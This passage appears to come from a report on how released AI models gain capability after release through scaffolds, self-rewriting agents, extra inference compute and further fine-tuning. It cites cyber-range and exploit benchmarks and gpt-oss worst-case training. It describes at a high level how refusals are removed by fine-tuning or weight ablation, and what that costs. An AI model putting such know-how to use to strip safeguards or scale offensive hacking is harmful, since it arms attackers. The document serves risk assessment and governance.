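The InterCode-CTF and Naptime results are now old, as are the models involved. In 2025, Wei and colleagues used the InterCode-CTF hacking exercises to measure how much someone with a small budget could improve an open-weight model without outside help. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solved 58% of the 36 exercises they had set aside for testing in a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, they raised the success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%.

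Wei and colleagues tried five techniques, including fine-tuning, and the most effective one left the weights unchanged. After each failed attempt, the model rewrote its own task prompt based on what had gone wrong and started again. Part of the gain came from having several attempts, but rewriting the prompt also worked better than repeating the same one. The technique requires an environment that can be reset. In environments where every action has lasting effects, they found much less room for improvement on such a small budget.

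Newer models' scores also vary with the scaffold. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues list scores for Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, to 81.8% in the ForgeCode scaffold, though they could not reproduce the ForgeCode score from its published code. Scores for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 13.9% to 37.6%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

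The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is larger than the gain a careful tester would miss. Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% with an openly available scaffold, so a tester using it would have come within about seven points of the highest score on the list. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in the same five scaffolds on office tasks and found a median gap of 8.6 points between the best and the worst, and a maximum of 15.4.

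In some tests, the scaffold mainly affects the cost of solving a task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three open-weight models in three scaffolds, and Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. For someone on a fixed budget, the more efficient scaffold also increases effective capability, because the same money pays for twice as many solved tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. A user with several scaffolds can therefore get the model to solve more tasks than it would with any one of them, even if all the scaffolds get the same score.

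### Scaffolds written by models

People wrote most of these scaffolds by hand, reading logs of failed attempts and adjusting the program. Models can now do much of this work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a programming agent rewrites its own code while the model inside it stays the same.

1. The system starts with one simple agent, which has a command line and a file editor and runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
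2. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores and few descendants.
3. The selected agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. It adds every version that runs and can still edit code to the archive, even if the score has fallen.

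After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first. It could edit single lines instead of whole files, made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose between them. The results were worse when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed agent to make the changes, or kept only the latest version instead of an archive. The score fell twice on the path to the best agent, which is why it helped to keep weaker versions.

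The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of tasks and the best one 59.5%. This newer model did no better than its predecessor in the first agent, so a tester who relied on that scaffold would have seen no progress. However, the first agent was deliberately basic, and the best one was only comparable to the leading human-designed open-source scaffold. The run also took about two weeks.

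Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness took a few hours to search for better scaffolds. A programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 writes new scaffolds after searching through the code, scores and full logs of every one it has tried. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds. In one experiment, on sorting texts into categories, the median scaffold reached 50% accuracy when the agent could read the full logs and about 35% when it had scores, with or without summaries, but not the full logs. This kind of search needs an agent that can work out from thousands of pages of logs why an attempt failed. Lee and colleagues think such a search became practical only around early 2026.

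Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how good different models are at improving a scaffold. Each model received a working but simple scaffold for another, fixed model and a limited number of test runs, and the final score came from tasks it had never seen. They expressed the result as a share of the possible improvement:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

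On a set of questions about documents, g rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases. The fixed model started at 34%, so the oldest release raised that score to about 36% and the newest to about 66%. Five successive Claude Opus releases ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, without a steady rise. The gains were much smaller on command-line tasks, where the highest g was 0.29.

Automated design could speed up later gains. A search that takes hours can replace weeks of an engineer's work, so people may improve models that previously weren't worth the effort. Each stronger model may also design better scaffolds for all the models already released. The set of known methods for an old model, E(t), can then grow even if nobody does research on that model specifically. Scaffolds are also ordinary code that people can copy and, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result shows, reuse with a different model.

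A weaker model's own abilities still limit how much a better scaffold designer can improve its performance. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that less capable models were harder to improve. It also found that a cheaper designer model produced worse scaffolds, even though its lower price allowed more rounds of search.

The scaffold may eventually come with the model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The developer Ornith (2026) trains open-weight models to write a suitable scaffold for each task. That training does change the weights, but anyone who downloads such a model can then use it to write scaffolds.

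### Formatting repairs and tuning to the test

Sceptics can argue that many of these gains have little to do with ability. A better scaffold may only stop a model from losing points for badly formatted answers, or suit the quirks of one benchmark.

Formatting accounts for some of the gains. When Turtayev and colleagues stopped forcing their agent's output into a valid format, it solved 73 exercises instead of 81, the largest loss from any change to the scaffold itself. The old limit of ten actions had often stopped agents after they found the answer but before they submitted it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise traced the gains from scaffolds that strong models wrote for weaker ones mainly to ordinary code, sorting questions by type, and strict answer formats.

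A low score on a safety test is less trustworthy if formatting errors caused it, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would fix them. But fixing the formatting raises the score only once, so a forecast that assumes such gains will continue will be too high.

Tuning to the test is the more serious problem for claims about automated design. Lee and colleagues searched for their command-line scaffold on the same 89 tasks they used for its final score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split a later version of that benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for the final test. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that a scaffold gained 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it, 0.06 on similar tasks and 0.03 with a different model, with no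 clear gain on unrelated tasks.

Other gains have held up on tasks that were not used in the search. The best scaffolds in *HarnessOpt-Bench* improved scores on hidden tasks, although those scores were usually lower than the best ones visible during the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on a different programming benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The starting point may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Both of these studies began with deliberately simple scaffolds, whereas the one that found no gain began with a scaffold that already solved most tasks. Automated search seems good at bringing a poor scaffold up to a decent standard, but there is less evidence that it can go much further.

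Chance can also look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks, but random variation between runs was about half as large. Larger comparisons are more convincing. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined results that developers submitted to SWE-bench. The median spread was 15.6 points between scaffolds running the same model, compared with 5.4 points between repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model.

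Even a scaffold that works on only one kind of task can matter for safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model may need it for a single purpose and can tune the scaffold to that purpose. Tuning requires practice tasks that resemble the real one and a quick, reliable way to tell whether an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues point out that hacking often provides both. Tuning would be much slower for a task in which each trial takes weeks of laboratory work.

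## Gains from spending more computing on each task

A user with a good scaffold can still get more out of the same model by paying for more computing. With ten million tokens, for example, the user can use them all on one long run, in which the agent explores and fixes its mistakes, or make ten separate attempts of a million tokens each and keep the best result. A long run suits tasks with many steps that build on one another, while separate attempts suit tasks on which the model picks a good approach only some of the time, because each attempt starts fresh.

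### One long run or ten shorter ones

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared the two options in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. They then worked out how the models would have scored with the same total split across ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it.

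| Tasks | Total tokens | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
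| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 30 million | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, so splitting the budget into fresh attempts helps even when the budget is small. The tasks in the last three rows require an agent to do a lot of work before it makes progress, and splitting a smaller budget would leave every attempt too short. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with a single long run, although the test had only twelve problems.

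### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

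If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, put the average cost of a run at around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, each success would cost about $1,000 for a model with a 1% success rate. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell as runs got longer, then rose because agents that had already gone wrong kept using tokens.

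The formula overestimates the gain from repeated attempts if failures are correlated. Suppose the 1% is an average over many tasks, and the model succeeds 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. A hundred attempts at each task would then solve about 10% of the tasks instead of 63%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

Models tend to repeat their errors. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models received no feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and few runs used up their tokens. A separate attempt starts without the earlier wrong answers in its context, but the same weights and prompt are still likely to produce similar ideas.

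### Why someone has to recognise the success

If only one of a model's 300 answers is good, it is useful only to someone who can identify it. In software exploitation, a program can often check each attempt at almost no cost, so the attacker pays mainly for the model's tokens.

In laboratory biology, checking a model's suggestion means running an experiment, which can take weeks and may fail because of the person's technique rather than the model's advice. Testing 300 different suggestions could require 300 experiments, so being able to generate them cheaply would save little.

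An imperfect check can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose three of the 300 suggestions are correct, and a reviewer accepts all three but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 18 suggestions would pass, including the three correct ones, so the user would run about 18 experiments instead of 300. Better reviewers, including other AI models, could therefore raise an old model's effective capability even in fields where experiments stay slow.

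AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that gains appear strongest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, hacking and mathematics. They may be weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. AISI did not test laboratory work, so its results support the contrast with biology only indirectly. On the exam questions, which offer a closer comparison, allowing repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

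The table's large gain on HealthBench needs the same caution, because the grader picked the best of ten answers, which a patient could not do. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, since models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. In a small pilot, however, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

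### Simulated network attacks with up to 100 million tokens

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are practice networks with weaknesses built in. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These results depend heavily on the token limit. No model finished the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have shown all of them failing to finish. Mythos Preview was still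 making progress at 100 million.

Other models stopped improving much earlier. GPT-4o's curve flattens early in the chart described by the technology news site The Decoder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off within the tested range, apparently because the next steps were beyond its ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

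AISI cannot tell from these curves whether a stalled model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to plan over such a long task. A scaffold with better memory and planning, added after release, might help a model that struggled to plan but would probably do little for one that lacked the skill.

A stall also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Mythos Preview got stuck in AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, but McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version completed both ranges.

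These ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. In December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Repeated attempts help little when a model's chance of success is close to zero, and here the change came from a new model.

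### How quickly the gains slow down

On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. If this pattern held exactly, each doubling in the example would add 5.4 points, and reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens, roughly 13 times as many as reaching 30%.

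The pattern makes sense if tasks differ greatly in how much work they need. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Each increase in the token limit therefore makes another group of tasks feasible. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

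Results elsewhere vary. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens increased FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 points, though some models gained far more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual maximum of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so with a better one, scores might keep rising at larger budgets before levelling off.

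Extra reasoning can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition math problems. Their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. A longer run can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, though both models tested are small and old by current standards.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with independent attempts over budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated an agent's solutions at different budgets using Elo, the system that ranks chess players. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. When ten attempts compete against a single one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins with odds of 10 to 1, which correspond to 400 points. All four agent systems kept improving over the whole range, but their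 rate of improvement peaked and then declined, until longer runs lost their advantage over independent attempts.

### What a run costs and who can pay

A full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On Zero Energy, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to AISI.

Using a model with cheaper tokens saves money only on tasks the model can do. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On The Last Ones, however, DeepSeek's run stalled early.

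Three hundred runs at $85 each would cost $25,500, which a small criminal group could afford. A task that takes a person weeks might need 10 billion tokens per run. At the same price per token, each run would cost $8,500, and 300 runs would cost more than $2.5 million. A government could pay that for a valuable target, but most other attackers could not.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper models

An unchanged model can also cross a threshold because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at completing a certain attack for $50 or less, and its model needs 100 million tokens to complete the attack, which cost $85. If the price per token fell by 42%, the same run would cost just under $50.

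How soon this happens depends on the price of running that particular model. In *The plunging price of thought*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach the score at each date, using any model, so it doesn't show how fast the price of running a single model falls.

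Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. Luna is a different model, so its low price did not make o3 cheaper to run.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separated the two effects using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year, while a price index adjusted for the quality of the models on sale fell by about 52% a year. At the same-model rate, the cost of the run in the example above would take more than five years to fall from $85 to $50. At Epoch AI's rate, a newer model would offer equal performance for $50 within three months.

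The 10% figure is probably too low for open-weight models. A provider can keep its posted price high while its costs fall, whereas someone running a downloaded copy benefits directly from cheaper chips and more efficient software.

The quality-adjusted figures are also uncertain. Leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data moved Zhu's index by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with its total fall of 0.73. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

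The developer of an old model should care whether that model has become cheaper or a new one has replaced it, because only the first change means that the developer's own release has crossed the threshold. The difference may not matter to someone planning an attack.

### Ord's argument about governance

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, discussed what using more compute on each task means for regulation. He expanded the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a California law. These thresholds work best if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

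Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. If the gains continued over four such steps, 10,000 times more inference compute would match 81 to 10,000 times more pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below both legal thresholds, uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷, which is above them. Few people could pay for this on every task, but someone might do it for a few important ones.

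Ord expects open-weight models, and the theft of closed ones, to matter somewhat less if performance depends more on inference, because a company that gets the weights for free still has to pay for the computing to serve its customers. But Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, since more models would be good enough for them. This exception matters a great deal for released models because a single attack may involve only a few tasks. Ord's weapons example is a difficult case, however, as a user would find it hard to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

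Enforcement also becomes harder, because training a leading model takes one very large data centre, while many smaller ones can share the work of running it. Ord therefore expects data-centre monitoring, checks on customers and export controls on chips to become less effective. However, if the first systems to match human workers are expensive to run, fewer copies can operate at once and governments may have some time to study them.

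Ord would keep training-compute thresholds because the most heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference. Current techniques often reach plateaus that more computing cannot overcome without further engineering. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute.

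Developers can also train a model on outputs that took a lot of computing to generate, which may let it produce similar results with much less. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. During training, its network repeatedly learned to imitate the moves it had found by searching ahead, then searched again from this stronger starting point. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Ord considers it unclear whether language models could improve in the same way for as long, particularly on tasks where no program can check the answer.

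## Gains from further training of released weights

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further, which changes the weights themselves, unlike better prompts, better scaffolds or more computing. This training can remove the model's refusals, so that it does things it was already able to do, or add skill, so that it succeeds at tasks it used to fail.

Removing a model's refusals produces no further gains once the model never refuses. Training that adds skill has no such limit, and it can take a model past a capability threshold that it would have been below at release even without refusals. One training run can do both, so a higher score afterwards is not a measure of how much the model has learned.

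### How further training changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program shows the model requests paired with good responses. For each token of a response, it calculates how likely the model was to produce that token and adjusts the weights to make it slightly more likely. Because the model learns by imitation, a person or another model must already be able to write good responses. A few examples can be enough to change how a model behaves. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed most refusals from a range of open-weight models by training on just 51 examples. Their software handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight H100 chips, which would cost $16 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour rental price used for Olmo 3.

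Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the training program has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. A low-rank adapter avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and d columns, the adapter replaces it with

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, W holds about 67 million weights, while B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The adapter can make only changes that fit this restricted form. That is usually enough to alter a model's habits, but it may be too little for a large body of new skill.

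In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a good answer as long as the grader can recognise one, so the model can become better than any example its trainers could have supplied. But unless the grader gives credit for partial progress, the model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. If it solves a kind of task once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each task, about 98% of the tasks will produce no success to learn from.

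Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks, and each one can take hours when the model works as an agent. The extra training run for Olmo 3.1 Think, which has only 32 billion parameters, would have cost about $226,000.

Removing refusals is far cheaper, even from a very large model. It doesn't always require training, since people can also edit the weights directly, a technique known as refusal ablation or abliteration. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, with about 2,200 chip-hours, costing roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200.

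### Willingness multiplied by ability

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI wanted to measure how much danger a model's refusals hide. They measured willingness and ability separately because they knew of no test that measured both together by comparing a model's answers to realistic dangerous questions with correct answers written by experts. Publishing such a test could itself be dangerous.

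For willingness, they used the compliance rate, which is the share of dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that a model answers instead of refusing. For ability, they used accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

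The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. Because willingness is one of its factors, the product can rise sharply while the model's ability stays the same.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, which kept the product of accuracy and compliance below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion, where the model refused less often. Without safeguards, compliance was as high as 95%. At that rate, the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.81. The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with size because larger models had more knowledge for refusals to hide. Someone who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase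 in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen 2.5 models.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so nearly all of the gap came from ability that the models already had. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while refusal ablation had little effect on quality.

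The multiple-choice format distorts the numbers somewhat. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would get about 25% by guessing. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% becomes 40% and 85% becomes 80%, so ability doubled between the smallest and largest models instead of rising by about half. The true gap may therefore grow faster with size than the product suggests.

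Its absolute level is harder to interpret. Choosing the right multiple-choice answer is much easier than giving someone reliable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the product is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand further training.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

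Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Other developers had typically reported how often the released version of an open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after retraining.

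The study assumed an adversary who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, a strong reinforcement learning system, the ability to collect training data in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Even $1 million is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. To simulate this adversary, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

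They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same.

#### Biology

For biology, they continued the reinforcement learning on questions from the field and trained the model to search the web as it reasoned. They mainly compared the result with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold in its safety framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

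The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it matched o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

Part of the improvement came from ending refusals. On one test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for this weakness. They also had many copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice questions and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results further.

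Wallace and colleagues then asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with downloadable models. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious training. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without advancing the frontier much, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

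The comparison was uneven because the other open models did not receive the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so it understates what they could do at worst. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it also means that several models already available may have been more dangerous than anyone had measured.

#### Hacking

After training on 264 capture-the-flag hacking exercises, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on harder, professional-level ones, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On five small practice networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

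Removing refusals and adding web browsing had helped most in biology but were of little use in hacking. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with hacking and happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general agent work, and a few hundred more exercises did not fix these faults.

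Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a precursor of o3, and a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best. Neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. Someone searching open-source code on their own computers could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

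These results are much less alarming than those of Wei and colleagues, who greatly improved an open-weight model on hacking exercises for less than $36. Differences in the models and exercises probably explain much of the gap. Wei's team used an older coding model and exercises for secondary-school students, whereas gpt-oss had already had long post-training for agent work and was tested on professional exercises. If a developer draws out most of a model's capability before release, others can gain less by training it further.

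#### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and they cite other work in which more elaborate ones helped. Their finding that scaffolding added little therefore applies only to the simple scaffolds they tried.

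An adversary might also add knowledge through more pre-training. OpenAI had filtered harmful biological material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. But the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts, so restoring the material might add little. OpenAI didn't test this.

"Worst-case" in the paper's title also covers only the methods that OpenAI had in the summer of 2025. The study estimates the best score those methods could achieve on one model within one budget.

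If developers compare each new open model only with earlier releases, a series of slightly more capable models can reach a dangerous level of capability even though each one looked acceptable. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers weigh absolute risk as well.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

A year later, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, got far more out of further training. It released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. On 14 August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

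| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | Exploit flaws, 869 tasks | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | The same | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Complete long command-line tasks | 4.6% | 28.3% |

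ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The ExploitBench figures are not the share of attacks that worked, because the test gives partial credit for each stage a model reaches and Z.ai combined the results of three runs on each flaw. GLM-5.3 scored lower on ExploitGym, where it solved 12% of tasks in two hours and 15% in six.

Its results also show that further training helped GLM-5.2 much more than extra time did. Tripling the two-hour time limit raised the number of tasks it solved from 29 to 39, while further training raised it to 105 under the original limit. Someone who had only given the old model more time would have seen a small part of the improvement that was possible.

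#### How Z.ai trained the model

Z.ai mostly scaled up methods it had already used for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of environments (simulated workplaces where the model attempts tasks). In one, the model had to find out why another model's training was slow, speed it up and prove that the output had not got worse.

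The model card describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected as post-training grew. But according to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had deliberately added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, a skill that helps defenders. The model improved at this as planned. Its ability to exploit those flaws, which is more dangerous, surprisingly improved even more. Someone who fine-tunes a model for harmless purposes could also strengthen a dangerous skill by accident, which is one of the routes to dangerous capability that Wallace and colleagues describe.

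#### Whether the gain is real

The scores in the table come from Z.ai, which has reasons to want high ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the release, points out that public benchmark results directly affect the company's share price. According to the model card, Z.ai used Claude Code as the scaffold when it tested GLM-5.3 on the hacking benchmarks, but the card doesn't specify whether GLM-5.2 had the same one. A better scaffold could explain part of the difference between the two models' scores.

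Bias in Z.ai's own testing is unlikely to explain most of the reported gain. CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 in July and got 21.4%, close to Z.ai's 24.4%, so Z.ai does not seem to have understated the old model's ability. Outside testers also found strong hacking ability in the new model, including Anthropic, which measured a rise from 0% to 4% on a harder exploitation test, as Vonk reports.

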